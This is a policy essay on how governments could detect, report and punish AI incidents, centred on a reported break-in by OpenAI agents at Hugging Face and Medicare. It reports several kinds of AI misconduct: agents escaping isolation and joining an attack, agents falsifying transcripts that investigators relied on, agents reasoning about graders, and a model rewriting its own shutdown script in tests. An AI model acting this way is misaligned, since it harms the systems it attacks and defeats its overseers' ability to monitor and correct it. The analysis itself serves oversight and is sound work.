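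| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies the breach | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
| Total delay | 10 days | 97 days |

Of the 97 days in the Medicare case, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and another 29 before it emailed the government. The prime minister announced the breach 14 days after the email, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. The email had gone to a public inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

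Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI said that it had wanted to complete its investigation first, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). Services Australia has also been slow to report data breaches. An audit of 165 breaches that it reported to the privacy regulator over seven years found that it had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them (iTnews, *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*).

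Outside researchers found a third case, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki and posted there about 18,000 times in two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The number of known breaches therefore depends heavily on how hard companies look and what they choose to announce.

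### When a company must report

OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states use the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. The break-in injured nobody, so it would count only under the clause on deceptive models, which requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company may need a long investigation to decide whether the risk meets that threshold, even though a report is supposed to help start such an investigation. Even a compulsory report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

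The EU's rule is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed a European code of practice that sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company has filed a report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web. Since the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, it isn't clear which deadline applied, if any.

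If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to send it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Because the deadline starts only when a company discovers a breach, the rule would have done nothing about the first 54 days and could even reward a company for not looking. The law therefore needs to require monitoring as well as reporting. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with laws that require companies to report the results of risk assessments but set no minimum for them. A company can then reduce what it has to report by investigating less.

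Companies may also stop volunteering information if regulators use it against them. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that badly designed rules could leave government and industry less informed. The concern is reasonable, since California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own disclosures about its agents. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could reduce the fine for companies that promptly report a breach and keep the full fine for those that conceal one.

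### Who can look inside a developer

Those who might detect a breach differ in what they can see and in what they can do about it.

| Who looks | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, which then reports itself | Everything it records | None | Can stop at once, if its managers agree |
| Paid auditor | What the contract allows | Limited, because the client chooses and pays | Can refuse to approve the company's controls |
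| Embedded evaluator | Daily work, including unreleased models | Depends on who appoints and can remove the evaluator | Can warn; can stop work only if the law says so |
| Government tester | Often only models that companies submit | Independent of the company, though not of politicians | Potentially the greatest, if a statute grants it |
| Whistleblower | Whatever the job reveals | Depends on protection from dismissal | Can only alert others |

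METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much access a developer can give outside investigators when it chooses to. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began eight days after the company's disclosure and published 36 days after it. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. When they complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more.

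METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR could state whether anything important had been removed. METR acknowledged that it made some judgments partly to keep other developers willing to invite investigators. It stood by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have needed to consider this.

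In future investigations, METR wants to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder. This access would go beyond an ordinary audit. An auditor under the White House accord could confirm that a company has a monitoring tool without learning that its staff ignored the tool's alarm.

An embedded evaluator might have heard about both the May observation and the June alarm and connected them before July. But OpenAI's employees had the same information and missed the connection, so access alone isn't enough. The evaluator would also need a way to make the company listen. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are there because the company invited them. A government tester who sees only models ready for release would have missed the incident, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

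Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps, because someone inside the company nearly always knows about a breach. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's SB 53 already protects some of these employees, but mainly when they report a violation of that law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer worried about the June alarm would have had to guess whether reporting it was protected. A law that protected any honest safety report to a regulator would remove that uncertainty but lead to more false alarms.

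### What counts as proof

The test log and the release date may be enough to prove a breach if the law requires a specified test, but if it requires "adequate" safeguards, the regulator must prove what a careful developer would have known at the time. In the Hugging Face case, that means finding out what OpenAI's managers knew in June. METR mainly studied the agents' behaviour, so a court will need other evidence.

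The company also holds most of that evidence. Some state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A regulator could instead receive these records in confidence, as Amodei proposes for the sensitive details of incidents.

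AI adds an unusual difficulty because the system under investigation may alter the evidence. METR found small falsifications by agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. These falsifications did not prevent METR from reaching its conclusions, but they are a good reason to require logs that agents can't edit.

An investigator would also have too much to read. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board. At one minute each, one investigator working 40 hours a week would need 29 weeks to read them, before opening any of the roughly 1,300 much longer transcripts. METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. A regulator would have to do the same and check enough of the results by hand to satisfy a court.

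### The first legal actions

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The suit's two main claims, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), are that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and so amount to a "public nuisance" under state law, and that the company deceived people about how safe its work was. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards.

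Neither claim needs a special AI law, which helps because the state's reporting law may not cover the incident. But public nuisance is a vague standard. In California it must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI can argue that its agents attacked only a few organisations. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", which looks stronger given the warnings in May and June. The deception claim depends on comparing OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. Bonta may also have leverage from the binding agreement OpenAI signed when he approved its restructuring in 2025, which included security commitments (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

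The European Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave documents to its AI Office voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or delay them until January.

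The legal basis would be the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce risks from the most powerful models, secure them, and report serious incidents. However, Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was never on the market.

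The Commission has several possible answers. Stanciuc's article cites people who think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although an accidental escape isn't obviously that kind of test. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack. If OpenAI was already offering it in Europe, the Commission could build its case on that model.

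The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory. It is much harder to defend when an experiment leads to a break-in at another company, but a court has to apply the wording lawmakers chose. The companies may also object to the timing, because the Commission gained its power to fine them on 2 August, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the technology. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which is far more than Bonta has asked for. Unlike Bonta, they are private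 plaintiffs, so California's unfair competition law requires them to show that they lost money or property, although an organisation can sometimes count what it spent on responding to the conduct. No court has yet decided either Californian case.

### Court cases and release dates

California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. By then OpenAI had been selling its next major model, Astra, for 74 days. The state filed quickly by legal standards, but most of the wait for an outcome is still to come. In an earlier public nuisance case, Californian local governments sued makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled in 2019.

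European cases can take nearly as long. The Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in November 2010, fined the company in June 2017 and won the last appeal in September 2024. The newer Digital Markets Act has worked faster. The Commission opened a case against Apple under it in March 2024 and fined the company 13 months later. A developer that releases a model every three months would release four in the time it took to fine Apple and 26 in the time it took to fine Google.

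A judge can act sooner with an interim order. In California, a judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The order could require OpenAI to keep its records, admit an independent monitor or stop one kind of test until the test was better isolated. Judges grant narrow orders like these more readily than a halt to all development, because a company could lose its market position if the halt proved to be a mistake.

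In an August letter, the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show they were safe. A letter can't compel a company to stop, but an injunction could. An injunction would be less useful once a model has been on sale for months, because a judge, like a regulator, will hesitate to withdraw something customers depend on.

The Commission can also act before it imposes a fine. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding instead of requesting a withdrawal. They would then be enforceable without a long trial. In competition law, the Commission has rarely used interim orders. Its 2019 order against the chip maker Broadcom, imposed less than four months after it opened the case, was its first in 18 years.

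### Volkswagen and Boeing

The Volkswagen case shows how long a company can deceive a regulator that checks its products only in official tests. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the emissions test and reduced pollution during it, so the cars passed every year. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, published road measurements showing that one car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the cheating only in September 2015, about 16 months after the researchers published, when regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

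A small university team could expose Volkswagen because anyone could get hold of its cars, but no outside team can get hold of an unreleased AI model. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to. OpenAI found that its agents reasoned explicitly about how the graders would score them. Inspectors therefore need to observe models in ordinary use as well as in official tests. More encouragingly, Volkswagen admitted cheating when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new cars, which would have kept them off the market, after a year of questions had failed to get an admission.

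Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company does much of its own inspection. Boeing developed the aircraft under pressure from the rival Airbus A320neo. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to about 1,500 Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf under a federal office of just over 40 people. Boeing gave a flight control system more power during development, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

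*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came five months after the first. A regulator can thus have the evidence and the power to act and still wait too long.

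The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. AI regulators will face the same temptation, since the people who best understand a frontier model usually work for its developer. An AI law can rely on developers' own tests, but only if the regulator has enough experts to check the important decisions itself and hears about every major change.

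### What good inspection requires

Despite the 737 MAX, aviation is also good evidence that inspection can work. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while carrying hundreds of millions of passengers a year. Inspection isn't the only reason, because aircraft improved and airlines lose customers after a crash. But the system gives several people a chance to catch each mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is separate from the FAA and can demand evidence. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, even when the full investigation takes more than a year. An investigator of AI breaches could also publish early facts.

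Bank supervision is a closer model for embedded evaluators and provides better evidence about cause and effect. Government examiners work on the premises of large American banks and can see confidential records. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks of similar size that received different amounts of supervision. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive more, so a bank that ranks high in one district can be compared with a similar bank that ranks lower in another. The banks with more supervision made safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less.

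Evidence for this comes from 1983, when an American regulator of savings banks moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its supervisors quit rather than relocate. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that savings banks in the district then took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. The written rules had not changed, so the loss of experienced supervisors is the most likely explanation.

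Bank examinations fail when nobody acts on the findings. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not forced the bank to fix its problems fast enough. If evaluators were embedded in AI companies, the companies would therefore need a deadline for fixing each problem found and a penalty for missing it.

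Enforcement would need fairly few people because there are so few frontier developers. Four evaluators at each of five companies would make 20. The three teams estimated earlier, with five people each, could review new models, and a dozen investigators and lawyers would bring the total to 47. Finding 47 suitable people is harder than paying them. They would need to understand how developers train models, how to investigate a security breach and how to preserve evidence for a court, and the companies they inspect would be trying to hire them.

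Banks pay fees that fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of their main federal supervisors, and the office can pay its staff more than most government agencies can. An AI regulator could also charge the developers it supervises, provided that no developer could choose who inspects it or cut the inspectors' pay. The regulator would also need its own computing budget. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to investigate one incident, and a public inspector shouldn't have to ask the company under investigation for those resources.

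## Competitors outside the law's reach

Inspectors can enter only companies the law covers. In the game between A and B, suppose A's country imposes an expected penalty *E* for crossing the line and B's country has no such law.

| | B holds the line | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds the line** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns −2, B earns 8 |
| **A crosses** | A earns 8 − *E*, B earns −2 | A earns 1 − *E*, B earns 1 |

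B gains 3 by crossing whatever A does, so it crosses. As before, the penalty deters A if *E* is above 3, because losing 2 is then better than earning 1 − *E*. But A now loses 2 and B earns 8, whereas without the law each would earn 1.

When the law bound both companies, each was better off by 4. Now that it binds only A, A is worse off by 3 and would spend up to that amount on lobbying for repeal or on moving to B's country. Its investors and employees have similar reasons to oppose the law, as does any minister who wants a national champion. They can cite the contracts A lost, but the law's supporters can't identify the accidents it prevented. A foreign rival therefore makes the law harder to keep in force, even though A goes on obeying it.

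The public may still gain from the law, because both companies would cross without it and only B crosses with it. If each crossing did 50 in harm to the public, the law would prevent 50 in harm while A lost 3, and the government could afford to compensate A. This reasoning fails if the first crossing does all the harm.

### The argument that others will do it anyway

Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, applies a similar thought to countries. If the United States adopts limits and others don't, he writes, the effort is "symbolic at best". Fauchet wants a global agreement, but opponents of regulation use the same point to argue against any national rule.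 Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Foreign rivals are close behind.
2. They would cross the same line.
3. Crossing it would give them a lasting advantage.
4. Domestic restraint therefore achieves nothing.

How close the rivals are depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the remaining performance gap at around 3 percent. Government testers found a much larger gap in cybersecurity. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their own choice in 20 cases on average,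 and K3 in none. However, K3 did complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network in one of ten attempts.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models* found that models anyone can download were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. Ahmed (2026) suggested in November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The premise is therefore true if "close" means less than a year.

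A seven-month lead leaves room for some rules but not others. The six-week network test would use up about a fifth of it. Every release would come six weeks later than it otherwise would, but the delays wouldn't accumulate, because the developer can build its next model during the test. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve later ones, and those delays could accumulate. If research stopped during each wait and rivals lost no time, the third or fourth wait would use up the lead.

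Rivals would probably lose some time, though, because they learn from the leader. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of having "distilled" Anthropic's technology, meaning that it trained a model on the answers of Anthropic's models. If he is right, Moonshot depends partly on Anthropic's progress and would slow down when Anthropic did.

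There is some evidence that Chinese developers would break ethical limits that American developers keep to. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them.

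On 3 December, about a week after that result, DeepSeek published a policy on severe risks. 刘 (2026) describes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* how the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| How capable the model is in an area | What DeepSeek requires before anyone may download it |
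|---|---|
| Below the best downloadable model | Ordinary safety tests |
| At or above the best downloadable model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of an ample margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines |

This is a voluntary commitment with the usual weaknesses. DeepSeek judges the margin itself, and its own staff make up the committee and decide when to invite outside experts. The comparison also works like a competitor clause, since a model can move into a less strict category when a rival releases a stronger model. But DeepSeek is now writing down limits much like those of American developers, which makes it harder to assume that Chinese companies would do whatever an American company refused to do.

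The Chinese government could make such limits binding. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing certainly has the power to stop Chinese companies from releasing downloadable models but has not decided how to balance openness against control. Its rules for domestic AI services are already well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring, so it has experience enforcing rules on these companies.

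The evidence for a lasting advantage is weaker. If being ahead helped a country pull further ahead, the American lead should have grown since 2023, but it has stayed between four and 14 months. A commercial advantage can still outlast a technical one, because customers may stay for years with the company they signed with first. AI that automates AI research could change the pattern. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that a small lead might then grow into a much larger one, but consider it "not at all clear" that any country could turn this into permanent dominance. They also warn that a government may attack first if it expects a rival to use AI to threaten its survival, so the leading country can make itself safer by showing that it would not use its lead that way.

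Even if foreign rivals eventually do what the law forbids, restraint can give defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the gap between frontier and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best restricted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI estimated this period at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If a leading developer released a frontier model without safeguards, defenders would lose this period entirely.

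But models behind the frontier are already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3 studied repairs to Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Restraint at the frontier gives people time to prepare for such models, and its value depends on whether they use that time.

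### When a rival's breach changes the answer

A rival's breach matters most when a single breach is enough to cause nearly all the harm, as when an unguarded model can help a terrorist make a virus. Once such a model is public, a government could reasonably spend less effort on guarding equally capable models and more on other defences, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA. Similarly, Lawfare reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer think AI's offensive cyber abilities can be confined to well-meaning users, and want organisations to prepare.

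Other lines protect people from the company that serves them. Suppose B uses its companion chatbot to manipulate lonely users into paying for more time with it. A then has a commercial reason to do the same but no moral excuse, because its own users would suffer just as much as if B had never done it. The same is true of selling private conversations or producing sexual images of real people without their consent. A country also doesn't need a treaty to protect its residents from such abuse, because it can bind every company that serves them, including foreign ones.

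British defenders of the slave trade argued that France and other rivals would take over whatever Britain gave up. The prime minister, William Pitt, answered in 1792 that the trade would never end if each nation waited for all the others. Parliament banned it in 1807. Traders from other countries carried on for another six decades, so the prediction was largely correct. But that did not excuse British traders, and Britain used treaties and its navy to make other countries stop. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year.

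### How a law reaches foreign companies

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies want access to the European market, and making one product for the whole world is often cheaper than making two. Suppose A's country makes up 30 percent of the market and bans B's product if B crosses the line. By crossing, B can win only the other 70 percent, worth 7, and suffers its own harm of 2. That leaves B with 5, the same as it earns by holding the line. If the country's share is any larger, B earns more by holding the line.

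If B can sell a careful version in A's country and a careless one elsewhere, the share has to exceed 60 percent. The imaginary developer from the discussion of fines made a fifth of its sales in the EU, which is too little in either case. The EU and the United States together might be enough if they adopted the same rule.

Some rules are easier than others to apply country by country. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a rule about training tends to affect customers everywhere. But release dates can easily vary by country, so B could sell its model in Asia immediately and in Europe six weeks later, after finishing the network test.

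Companies have sometimes responded to one jurisdiction's rules by changing their products everywhere. Apple put the EU's standard charging socket on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023, more than a year before the deadline. That year, Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there. Days before the service returned, OpenAI let users in every country keep their conversations out of its training data.

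Companies have also withheld products from the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there two months later than in most of the world. Apple kept its main AI features off European iPhones for about five months after their American launch, and in 2024 Meta refused to license its new image-reading Llama models to companies based in the EU. Europeans avoided any risks from these products but also lost their benefits, and the products stayed the same elsewhere. Most of these cases were about privacy or competition law, so they are only indirect evidence of what a safety test would do.

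The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, so a company can't escape a rule about sales by moving its headquarters. Rules about training and internal research are easier to escape, because a developer could train a model in a data centre abroad, use it there to speed up its research and never offer it to European customers.

Governments could also restrict the chips that developers need. Few companies make them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around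 them.

These controls do more to slow Chinese developers than to make them careful. They depend on the buyer's country and the chip's power, so a Chinese company that completes every safety test gets no more chips than one that completes none. To enforce an ethical minimum, the United States would have to offer chips or cloud computing in return for compliance, which would conflict with its aim of staying ahead of China.

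When other governments copy a rule, a company that breaks it stands to lose more of the market. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of very large models to manage their risks. If the EU enforced a rule over its 20 percent of the market and countries with another 10 percent copied it, B would lose 30 percent of the market by breaking the rule, provided it could sell only one version of its product. Breaking the rule stops being profitable at that share.

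### Models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Releasing models this way weakens all of these levers.

If the EU bans an open-weight model, its residents can still download it from a website abroad and run it on their own computers. Regulators can punish a bank that uses the model, but criminals would ignore the ban. The developer may also have few European sales to lose. DeepSeek, for example, releases most of its models under the MIT licence, which lets others use and modify them free of charge.

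Chip controls mainly restrict training, which needs far more computing power than using the finished model. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, which most individuals can't afford but a well-funded criminal group can. That cost falls quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

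Imitation is also less effective, because a single country that permits the release can supply everybody else. AISI explains that after the release, the developer can't monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards on every copy, or withdraw the model. CAISI adds that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if these resist manipulative prompts well.

A ban on open-weight models would also have drawbacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Open models also let a hospital use AI without sending patients'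 records to an outside company.

A rule for these models therefore has to take effect before release, and the government best placed to enforce it is usually the developer's own. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that under DeepSeek's new policy, approval to offer a model online doesn't cover publishing its weights. Beijing made a similar distinction in October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relays a state-affiliated account's announcement that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

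The proposal mainly concerns national security and control of valuable technology, though one stated purpose is to prevent misuse of AI that writes malicious software. It would not control technology that is already public. But a government that can require registration before a release could also require the results of a network test.

### What states would have to verify

If B's government also imposed an expected penalty above 3, both companies would keep to the legal minimum and earn 5 again. Each government would then want to know that the other was enforcing its law. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for verifying limits on AI, most of which rely on controlling the chips. Inspectors would have to check that known data centres obey the limits, track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and find existing chips that somebody has hidden.

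For each measure, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing below which it stops working. The search for hidden chips fails first. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

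What a hidden site could achieve depends on the limit states agree on. In the table, each chip is assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum.

| Calculations needed to reach the limit | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ (the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk) | 29 days | 9.5 months |
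| 10²⁶ (the threshold in California's SB 53) | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 79 years |

Proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of computing set the limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations. Violators could exceed the lowest limit in a month with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably not detect. The highest limit would be much easier to enforce, but it would permit far more capable models. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in a little over three years.

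Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder. Public sources can link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. They can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But their estimate of when satellite detection fails rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, and an earlier agreement would leave fewer to find.

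Counting chips can't show whether a developer finished a safety test. Inspectors would have to visit the data centre, read the logs and rerun some of the work. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that rival states have checked on each other before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. Some inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory, where they could check what left without seeing everything inside. A trained model can leave a data centre through a cable, so inspectors there would need to see more of what is inside, and governments would worry more about spying.

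According to the same paper, Amodei thinks that stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, and that democracies will slow down only so far because they want to keep their lead over China. The United States and China have at least agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, AsiaOne reports. However, the channel doesn't let either side check the other's claims.

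Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after one country catches another in a breach. Suspending the offender's chip supply would be an obvious penalty while so few companies make chips, but it would lose force as China learned to make its own.

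## Whether governments will keep the rule under pressure

The missile treaty of 1987 lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. A government could just as readily change its mind about a domestic AI law. Companies can't waive the law, but a legislature can repeal it and a president can decline to enforce it. Governments have reasons to do either, because they want their own companies to beat foreign ones, they buy AI themselves, and the companies they regulate spend heavily to influence them.

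### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the department did with the model.

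In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were understandable, then gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

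Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he explained that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, but he didn't reject such weapons on principle. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

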